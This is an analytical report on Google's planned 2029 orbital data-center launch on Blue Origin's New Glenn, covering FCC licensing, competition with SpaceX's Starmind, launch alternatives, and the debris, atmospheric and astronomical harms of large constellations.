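The rules are meant to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they don't use. Blue Origin argues that it could not do this, because it would have no right to protection from interference in its radio band and would not keep others out. That is reasonable for frequencies, but it does not address crowding in orbit.

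The deadlines matter far more than the bond, which would cost less than a tenth as much as a launch. Blue Origin would have to launch 4,300 satellites a year to put up half of the constellation in six years.

The FCC accepted Blue Origin's application for review on 17 April, according to its *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). Acceptance means only that the paperwork looked complete enough to consider. The application was apparently still pending in early December. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) described SpaceX's 25 November approval as the first in the US for a network designed to process data in orbit. SpaceX waited about ten months for its decision, and a similar wait would give Blue Origin an answer in early 2027.

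In March, a critic quoted in *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026) pointed out that Sunrise lacked FCC approval, its network did not exist and its rocket had hardly flown. All three objections still hold nine months later.

### SpaceX as supplier, rival and investment

SpaceX launched Google's prototype in October 2026, while SpaceX's own plan for orbital data centers, called Starmind, was pending before the FCC. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, each satellite would supply its computers with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, and would send results to the Starlink network by laser.

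SpaceX gives a ratio of 70 kW per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, so a satellite would weigh about 2 tons. The light illustrative satellite has 39 kg per kilowatt, and Turyshev's estimate is 34 to 59. SpaceX would need a much lighter radiator and solar array than most engineers assume, and it hasn't yet shown that they work.

The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the first must be in orbit by 2033, and Inquisitr reports that SpaceX must launch all of them by 2040. The usual rule would have required half in orbit by late 2032 and the rest by late 2035, so the FCC gave SpaceX about five extra years to finish. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) notes that the FCC also required no bond. Blue Origin therefore has a fair chance of getting similar terms.

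Approval does not make a million satellites likely. At about 2 tons each, they would need some 20,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons apiece, which would take well over a century at the 145 flights a year that current US approvals allow. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case, but these figures support his view unless SpaceX can launch about ten times as often as it is now allowed to.

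Google also owns part of SpaceX. In January 2015, Google and the investment company Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of it. Press reports in 2025 put Google's own share at about 7%. The percentage has probably fallen since, because SpaceX issued new shares when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026.

Google's stake in SpaceX gives it little reason to prefer SpaceX's rockets. If SpaceX made a $50 million profit on a launch, a 7% shareholder's portion would be $3.5 million. But the shares are valuable as a hedge, because Google would benefit if Starmind succeeded and Suncatcher failed. At SpaceX's December 2025 valuation of $800 billion, 7% was worth $56 billion.

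### Which other rockets could carry the satellites?

The table assumes the light, 3.9-ton satellite and sets aside a tenth of each rocket's capacity for the frame that holds the satellites. The capacities to Google's orbit are rough estimates, except those for Ariane 6 and Falcon 9.

| Rocket | Light satellites per flight | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Glenn | 4 to 6 | 7-meter fairing | three flights, one failure |
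| Falcon 9 | 2 | hundreds of successful flights | several launches needed |
| Falcon Heavy | 4 or more | no failures in its first 11 flights | 5-meter fairing |
| Starship | more than 12 | lowest expected price | not yet in routine service |
| Vulcan | about 4 | can fly south from California | grounded in 2026, many orders |
| Ariane 6 | 3 | proven route to this orbit | many orders from Amazon |

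**Falcon 9 is the most realistic alternative.** In 2017 it carried 9.6 tons, including the frame that held the satellites, to a near-polar orbit at 625 km for the satellite phone company Iridium, and SpaceX recovered the booster. Google could launch six light satellites on three such flights for about $210 million at list price. That is slightly more than the highest estimate for New Glenn and about three times the lowest.

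Three flights would also spread the risk. A launch failure would destroy two satellites instead of all six, and Google could fix a fault found in the first pair before launching the next. These are good reasons to choose Falcon 9 for the experiment itself, if the satellites fit in its narrower fairing.

Falcon Heavy could probably carry the whole load at once. It flies rarely, but Google would have more than two years to arrange a launch. Starship might be ready by 2029 and would have more than enough room. However, Canales counts only two Starship flights that have reached orbit, and for a customer who needs a firm date in early 2029, it would be at least as risky as New Glenn.

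The other rockets are harder to book or to use. In 2022 Amazon ordered 38 launches on Vulcan and 18 on Ariane 6, and the Space Force also relies on Vulcan. China's Long March 5 is powerful enough, but US export rules prevent American companies from launching satellites on it. Rocket Lab's Neutron and Relativity Space's Terran R were both due to fly for the first time in late 2026, so for a 2029 launch either would be even less proven than New Glenn. Relativity may become a natural supplier later, because its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google and has spoken of putting data centers in orbit.

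### What Google gains from a second supplier

One practical attraction of New Glenn is its 7-meter-wide fairing. Engineers can fold a solar array and radiator fewer times to fit inside, which leaves fewer hinges and motors that could fail. Google would also learn how to release several large satellites from one rocket, which it would have to do repeatedly to build a constellation.

But Google will probably benefit most in the 2030s. Its cost forecast relies on SpaceX's prices falling to about $200 per kilogram. If SpaceX really needs thousands of flights a year to launch its own Starmind satellites, it may have few to spare for a competitor.

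SpaceX would also launch its own satellites at cost, while Google would pay the market price, so Google could lose to SpaceX on launch costs even if it had better chips. Suppose a Starship launch costs SpaceX $100 per kilogram and three-quarters of the price it charges is profit, which is the upper end of estimates for its current business. Google would pay $400 per kilogram. For a satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt, the difference is $12 million per megawatt, about as much as a data center building costs on the ground.

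A credible second supplier could reduce that profit. If competition lowered the price to $200, Google would save $8 billion per gigawatt, many times the cost of the 2029 flight. Google can hardly threaten to switch to a rocket it has never used, so a first launch with Blue Origin has some value as preparation.

That value depends on how cheap Blue Origin's rockets become. Unless Blue Origin develops a fully reusable rocket, SpaceX could charge Google well above $200 and still be cheaper.

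Blue Origin also overlaps less with Google than SpaceX does. Blue Origin has rockets but makes no AI chips, and its application does not name a chip supplier. SpaceX has rockets, a working satellite network and, since its merger with xAI, its own AI models. Google could conceivably supply TPUs for Sunrise, or TeraWave could carry Suncatcher's data to the ground, but neither company has said it is considering either arrangement.

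### Could Blue Origin use its position against Google?

The most serious concern is priority on the launch schedule. TeraWave's launches are due to begin a little over a year before Google's, on the same rocket, which already has a long queue. The current license allows barely enough flights to clear that queue by early 2029. Blue Origin can ask for a higher limit, but each flight it gives to TeraWave is unavailable to paying customers.

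Blue Origin's incentives depend partly on the FCC. If TeraWave has to meet the usual six-year deadline, the company will be under pressure to launch its own satellites before Google's. The waiver it wants for Sunrise would help Google, because Blue Origin could then delay those satellites to launch Google's.

A guaranteed place in the queue or fees for delay would protect Google, but neither company has disclosed whether the contract includes them.

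The danger to Google's designs seems smaller. A launch company normally has to know a satellite's mass, size, center of gravity and fuel, and how it responds to vibration. It does not need to know the chip layout, the software or the details of the laser links. Confidentiality clauses usually limit which employees can see the information and what they can do with it.

Even so, the mass and folded size of a rack-sized satellite would be useful to engineers still designing their own. If Blue Origin also learned the satellite's power, it could work out Google's kilograms per kilowatt, the number that most affects launch cost. The advantage would probably not last long, because Google has published much of its research and others can measure the satellites' size from the ground once they are in orbit.

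Depending on Blue Origin's prices is a problem only for later flights, since the companies have presumably agreed on the price of this one. The problem would become serious if Google built satellites too wide for most other rockets. Of the rockets in the table, only New Glenn and Starship have payload bays at least 7 meters wide, so Google would again have two suppliers, both competitors.

Google also competes in cloud computing with Amazon, which Bezos founded, and it will be paying Blue Origin, which he owns. GeekWire found it unclear whether Sunrise would work with Amazon's cloud business or compete with it. Either way, Blue Origin evidently means to sell to outside customers, since it has advertised for a director of commercial sales to data center markets.

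### What happened to other companies that hired a rival?

Amazon is the closest precedent because its Leo satellite network competes directly with SpaceX's Starlink. Amazon left SpaceX out of its large launch order in 2022. In December 2023, with the other rockets running late, it bought three Falcon 9 launches planned to start in mid-2025. SpaceX flew them between July and October 2025 and put 72 satellites into orbit. Amazon was evidently satisfied, because in early 2026 it disclosed an order for ten more launches.

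SpaceX's rocket business had served Amazon well, but SpaceX still opposed Amazon before the FCC. Amazon could not meet a 30 July 2026 deadline to launch half of its 3,232 satellites, and SpaceX opposed its request for more time, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). The FCC (2026) let Amazon continue but temporarily gave satellites launched after the deadline lower priority in using radio frequencies.

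The satellite internet company OneWeb had even less choice. It lost its Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and signed with SpaceX the next month, although it too competes with SpaceX's Starlink. SpaceX launched the first OneWeb satellites within nine months. OneWeb's experience supports having more than one launch supplier, since a customer can lose access to a rocket for reasons unrelated to engineering.

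AST SpaceMobile, whose phone service competes with one from SpaceX's Starlink, has also launched on SpaceX's Falcon 9. Converge Digest reported in May 2026 that Starcloud, an orbital data center company, would use Starlink's laser links. Starcloud would then depend on SpaceX for communications every day, a closer tie than a single launch.

These cases are fairly good evidence that SpaceX treats competitors as ordinary launch customers, but weaker evidence that Blue Origin does. SpaceX can easily fit in a rival's satellites because Falcon 9 flies more than a hundred times a year, whereas one extra customer noticeably affects New Glenn's schedule.

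Blue Origin's record as a supplier to a rival is mainly in engines. In 2014, ULA agreed to help fund the BE-4 engine for its Vulcan rocket, which competes with New Glenn for military launches. Vulcan was supposed to fly in 2019 but first flew in January 2024, partly because the engines were years late.

Vulcan flew with BE-4 engines a year before New Glenn did, so the delay does not suggest that Blue Origin put itself first. Google should probably worry more about Blue Origin being late for everyone than about being treated unfairly.

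### What Blue Origin gains

The contract is a sign of confidence in Blue Origin. Reuters calls it a major future mission for New Glenn after delays and the launchpad explosion in May. Google announced its choice while the rocket was still grounded, which may reassure other customers who are deciding whether to wait for New Glenn or leave.

The contract may also help Blue Origin raise money. SatNews' *Blue Origin Moves to Raise $10 Billion in First-Ever Outside Funding Round* (2026) reported in July that the company was seeking investors other than Bezos for the first time. Even at $200 million, Google's payment would equal 2% of the $10 billion sought. A well-known customer from outside Bezos's businesses is probably worth more to investors than the revenue, particularly because Amazon has placed the largest known commercial order for the rocket.

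The flight would also give Blue Origin experience it needs for Sunrise. Every Sunrise satellite needs a near-polar orbit, and Google will pay for one of New Glenn's first chances to carry a heavy load to that kind of orbit. Blue Origin's crews will also practice handling and releasing large computing satellites, even if they don't get to see the hardware inside.

Google is helping a possible competitor get started, though neither company has described the contract as preparation for Sunrise, and Blue Origin would learn some of the same things by launching TeraWave. The disadvantage to Google is small as long as Blue Origin lacks a finished satellite design, but it would be larger if Google later bought dozens of launches.

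## What would the satellites add to space debris and other harms in orbit?

The 2029 flight would add a few satellites to the more than 15,000 already working in orbit, so it would do very little harm to other satellites, the atmosphere or astronomy. Google's satellites face more danger from debris than they pose to other spacecraft. By a rough estimate, each has a 10% chance over five years of being hit by a piece of debris at least 1 cm wide.

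A constellation of tens of thousands of such satellites could do serious harm. US rules mostly limit the risk from each satellite, so the total risk can still become large.

### Are the critics worried about this flight?

The critics are talking about projects much larger than Google's. The astrophysicist Adam Becker warns that SpaceX's Starmind could cause a "cascading set of space junk collisions" and pollution from launches and re-entries, though he also calls the project a fantasy that would never happen (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites*). The doubts Reuters raised about Google's flight concern cost and heat.

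The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the safe use of space, has objected to parts of the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin plans. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026), written by two of the foundation's staff, explains why limits for single satellites work badly for very large constellations. It gives three typical limits: 99% of satellites leave orbit successfully, each has at most a 1-in-1,000 risk of a collision, and each has at most a 1-in-10,000 risk of injuring or killing someone on the ground.

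The table shows the expected totals if every satellite only just met these limits. These totals are upper bounds for compliant satellites, and a careful operator's totals would be lower.

| | Six satellites | Sunrise (51,600) | Starmind (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead satellites left in orbit | 0.06 | 516 | 10,000 |
| Collisions | 0.006 | 52 | 1,000 |
| People killed or injured | 0.0006 | 5 | 100 |

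The case against Google's flight is therefore indirect, because the harm would come from a large constellation that the flight could help make possible. That is a reason to set rules for large constellations early, but it only weakly supports stopping an experiment with a few satellites.

### Why sun-synchronous orbits are crowded

Tracking networks followed more than 44,000 objects in orbit in 2026, up from about 16,000 in 2005, according to European Space Agency (ESA) figures in *Space Debris Surge Threatens Climate Satellites as Avoidance Maneuvers Accelerate* (Tianjiangshuo, 2026). These objects include working satellites, dead ones, old rocket stages and fragments.

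Most dangerous debris is too small to track. ESA (2025) estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces are larger than 1 cm, and tracking networks follow fewer than 4% of them. An aluminum ball 1 cm wide weighs 1.4 grams, but at 10 km per second it has as much energy as a small car moving at about 40 km per hour.

Sun-synchronous orbits concentrate traffic because those at a given altitude all have nearly the same inclination. Earth-imaging satellites have used these orbits for decades, and seven of the nine orbital data center projects that Christensen and Shi list would use them at least in part. Four projects other than Google's have altitude ranges that include its 650 km.

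Satellites that follow one another around the same orbit move slowly relative to each other. The danger comes from orbits that cross:

- A dawn-dusk satellite and an imaging satellite that crosses the equator at 10:30 in the morning have orbital planes that meet near the poles, at latitudes of about 76 to 80 degrees. Their relative speed there is 8 to 12 km per second, depending on the dawn-dusk satellite's direction of travel.
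- Two dawn-dusk satellites can also travel in opposite directions, one heading north over the equator at dusk and the other at dawn. Their paths cross over the equator, almost head-on, at about 15 km per second.

Operators could avoid the head-on crossings by agreeing to fly all dawn-dusk satellites in the same direction. They would still have to deal with debris, whose direction they can't control.

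ESA (2026) sees the greatest need for traffic coordination between 400 and 600 km, where working satellites are most concentrated. Google's example altitude is just above this range. Debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes because the air is thinner, and above this range fragments can remain for decades or centuries.

### How likely is a collision?

The expected number of hits depends on four things:

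hits = debris density × relative speed × exposed area × time

Doubling any of them doubles the number of hits. The illustrative 100 kW satellite has 345 square meters of solar array and 90 square meters of radiator. Debris at an altitude of 650 km typically arrives from ahead and to one side, at about 48 degrees from the direction of travel if the relative speed is 10 km per second. From that angle, the sideways-facing array exposes about 260 square meters and the forward-facing radiator about 60.

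For pieces larger than 1 cm, assume a density of 2 per 10 million cubic kilometers. If debris were spread evenly up to 2,000 km, that would amount to about 250,000 pieces, roughly a fifth of ESA's total for all orbits. The calculation for one year is:

- The density is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per cubic kilometer.
- The relative speed is 10 km per second.
- The exposed area is 320 square meters, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ square kilometers.
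- A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds.
- Multiplying these gives 0.02 hits a year, or 0.1 in five years.

Each satellite therefore has about a 10% chance of at least one hit in five years, and six satellites together have a 45% chance. The density is uncertain, so the expected number of hits could be three times as high or a third as high. A satellite with a 500 kW rack and panels five times as large would have a 40% chance on its own.

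Most of these hits would make a hole in a panel, and the satellite might lose only a few solar cells or a section of its radiator.

Breaking up the whole satellite takes far more energy. Engineers commonly use a threshold of 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. To break up a 3.9-ton satellite, an object traveling at 10 km per second would need a mass of about 3 kg and would have to strike the main body. If objects larger than 10 cm are a tenth as common as those larger than 1 cm, and the body exposes 10 square meters, the chance of such an object hitting it is about 3 in 10,000 over five years. The chance that at least one of six satellites is hit is about 1 in 500, even if none of them maneuvers to avoid debris.

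### A breakup in a close formation

Satellites can also break up without a collision, when a battery bursts or leftover fuel explodes. ESA has counted an average of 9.8 accidental breakups a year over the past two decades, or 1.5 a year when it accounts for how long the fragments stay in orbit.

In Google's example formation, a breakup would threaten the neighbors immediately. NASA's standard breakup model gives about 9,500 fragments larger than 1 cm for an exploding rocket stage. Suppose a satellite produced the same number, they flew out evenly in all directions, and a neighbor exposed 220 square meters:

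- At 150 meters, about seven fragments would hit the neighbor within seconds.
- At 20 km, the chance of even one hit on the first pass would be about 1 in 2,400.

A satellite may well produce fewer fragments than a rocket stage, but even a tenth as many would give each close neighbor about a 50% chance of being hit. The fragments would move at tens or hundreds of meters per second relative to the neighbor, much slower than ordinary debris but fast enough to break solar cells and coolant tubes.

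No operator could move the other satellites in time. The fragments' orbits would also pass back through the place of the breakup, so the surviving satellites would have to leave the area.

This is a strong argument for flying the 2029 satellites tens of kilometers apart. Fast laser links would still work at that distance, and one accident would probably not destroy the rest of the mission.

### What rules would apply, and has Google applied?

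Google does not appear to have filed with the FCC for the 2029 satellites. Christensen and Shi report that SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space had applied by May 2026, and only SpaceX had approval in late November. Google or the company that operates the satellites could still apply in time for an early-2029 launch.

A rule the FCC adopted in 2022 requires satellites to leave low Earth orbit within five years of finishing their missions. The earlier international guideline allowed 25 years. A satellite can fall into the atmosphere and burn up on its own, or use its thrusters to come down sooner.

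The large panels would help a dead satellite fall sooner because they increase drag from the thin air. At 650 km and average solar activity, a dead and tumbling 3.9-ton satellite of the illustrative design would take very roughly six years to fall. A bigger panel is also easier to hit, but it shortens the time the dead satellite spends in orbit, so the two effects on collision risk nearly cancel. Google could start in a lower orbit or reserve fuel to make sure the satellites meet the limit, though a satellite that had already failed could not use the fuel.

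ESA has a stricter standard for its own missions. From the end of the mission until re-entry, the chance of colliding with anything larger than 1 cm must stay below 1 in 1,000. At 0.02 hits a year, Google's satellite would reach that limit about 18 days after its mission ended. The standard does not bind Google, but to meet it, a satellite with such large panels would have to come down much faster than the FCC requires.

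The FCC also asks operators how they will avoid collisions. In July 2026 it adopted licensing rules that require operators to share data on satellites' positions and movements (FCC, 2026). The FCC is seeking further comments on debris, so the rules for a 2029 flight could still change.

SpaceX's approval suggests that Google might face questions about its example altitude of 650 km, because the FCC has been most cautious about satellites above 600 km. SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for satellites above that height, which affects four of its six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). In January the FCC had also deferred a decision on Starlink satellites above 600 km, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). Google's six satellites should still be much easier to approve than thousands.

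In its Starmind decision, the FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). That leaves it little basis for limiting satellites' brightness. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) reports criticism that the FCC approved the plan without an environmental review.

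The rocket's second stage needs a disposal plan too. At its assumed empty mass of 25 tons, it would outweigh all six satellites combined, and if left at 650 km it could stay in orbit for decades. Blue Origin can prevent this by firing the engines once more to bring the stage down over an empty part of the ocean. ESA reports that the share of rocket stages making such controlled re-entries rose from 10% to more than 65% over the past decade.

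### Do avoidance and disposal work?

Satellite operators respond to concerns about debris mainly by pointing to automated collision avoidance. Starlink satellites receive collision warnings and change course without waiting for a person. SpaceX reported about 145,000 such maneuvers for the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 a year per satellite. No working Starlink satellite is publicly known to have collided with another tracked object, which is good evidence that the method works for objects large enough to track.

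Satellites cannot steer around debris that nobody tracks, and untracked pieces far outnumber tracked ones. Avoiding collisions also depends on other operators. SpaceX told the FCC that no operator can keep orbit safe alone, and asked others to publish similar data about their satellites' performance.

A tight formation would make avoiding debris harder. A satellite that moved out of the way could drift into a neighbor's path, so the whole group might have to move together.

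The record on disposal is weaker. ESA reports that among satellites that had to take action to leave low Earth orbit, the share that did so within five years ranged from 5% to 65% over the past decade, though the trend is upward. Heavy satellites do worse than light ones. Only 57% of satellites that weigh more than a ton and have ended their missions since 2020 are in orbits that will bring them down even within 25 years. Each of Google's satellites would probably weigh several tons.

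Many of those satellites are older designs, so 57% is too pessimistic for a new satellite with working thrusters. But Google's first large satellites will carry untested power and cooling systems, and a failure in either could leave the thrusters without electricity. A separate small battery and solar panel for the thrusters and radio would be a sensible precaution.

ESA also warns that better disposal is not enough in the long run, because collisions among existing objects would keep adding debris even if all launches stopped. If current trends continue, ESA projects that the long-term risk in low Earth orbit will reach four times the level it treats as a first target for sustainability. Because the projection covers 200 years, it indicates a long-term trend and is not a forecast for Google's mission.

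### Metals from re-entry and soot from launches

When a satellite burns up, its metal turns into vapor and fine particles, some of which sink into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the Earth's ozone. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025, according to ESA.

Daniel Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from high-flying research aircraft in 2023 and found aluminum and other metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles there. They estimated that planned constellations could raise the share to about half, but did not establish how much the metals affect ozone or the climate.

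In a 2024 study, José Ferreira and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate that a 250 kg satellite burning up in the atmosphere leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide, which can help chlorine destroy ozone. They estimated that satellites released about 17 tons of it in 2022 and expected large constellations to release more than 360 tons a year.

At the same ratio, six satellites of 3.9 tons each would leave 2.8 tons. That is about a sixth of the 2022 total, which is noticeable for one mission, but it would happen only once. If Sunrise used satellites of that mass and replaced them every five years, it would produce about 4,800 tons a year, 13 times Ferreira's figure for large constellations. The ratio is uncertain because a computing satellite contains a different mix of materials.

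Rocket exhaust also reaches the stratosphere. In 2025 Laura Revell and colleagues modeled a future with 2,040 launches a year and found that global average ozone would be 0.29% lower, with losses of up to 3.9% over Antarctica in spring. Most of the damage came from chlorine in the exhaust of solid-fuel boosters and from soot.

One New Glenn launch would add little to the more than 300 orbital launches that already take place each year. The rocket has no solid boosters, and its natural gas fuel should produce less soot than kerosene. Starship burns similar fuel, but Starmind's 20,000 flights would average about 2,900 a year if SpaceX flew them all between 2033 and 2040, more than all the launches in Revell's scenario. Scientists have few measurements of soot from large methane engines in flight, so the effect of so many launches is hard to predict.

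### How would the satellites affect astronomy?

A sunlit satellite leaves a bright streak across a telescope's image and hides whatever is behind it. Large numbers of satellites also brighten the whole sky slightly. In a July 2026 report for the European Southern Observatory, Olivier Hainaut calculated that the observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile could lose as much as 28% of its field of view. Most images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which photographs wide areas of the sky, could be unusable for several hours a night, according to *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026).

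Those losses would come from very large constellations. Six satellites would occasionally spoil an image, but even one large satellite can be very bright. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a 64-square-meter antenna, at times outshone all but a few stars. The illustrative satellite's solar array would have more than five times that area. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the length of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 meters.

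The dawn-dusk orbit should make Google's satellites dimmer than their size suggests. The array faces the Sun, so for most of the year people on the Earth's night side would see its dark back. At low latitudes, satellites at 650 km would also be visible mainly within about two hours of sunset or sunrise, but astronomers search for some near-Earth asteroids at those times. Around one solstice, part of the orbit passes over the night side, and some observers could see the array's bright side.

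Operators can dim a satellite with dark materials, mirror-like films that reflect sunlight away from Earth, and changes in how the satellite points. Astronomers ask for satellites no brighter than magnitude 7, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. In 2023 Anthony Mallama and colleagues measured an average magnitude of about 7 for SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini, so the dimming works to some extent, but many of the satellites were still brighter than the limit. Even a magnitude 7 satellite leaves a streak in a large telescope's image.

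Dark coatings would be a poor choice for Google's radiators if sunlight could reach them, because the coatings would absorb more heat. Keeping the radiators edge-on to the Sun helps reduce both the heat they absorb and the sunlight they reflect.

Telescopes in orbit face similar trouble. Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 560,000 satellites would leave streaks in about 40% of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and in 96% of those from three other space telescopes.

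Laser links could cause another kind of interference, which dimming the satellites would not prevent. NASA warned the FCC that Starcloud's beams could interrupt observations, damage sensitive detectors and blind the star trackers that satellites use to find their orientation, Christensen and Shi report. Google's beams would travel short distances between satellites, but any light that missed the receiving telescope would continue into space. Google can limit this risk by reducing laser power at close range and switching off any beam that loses its target.
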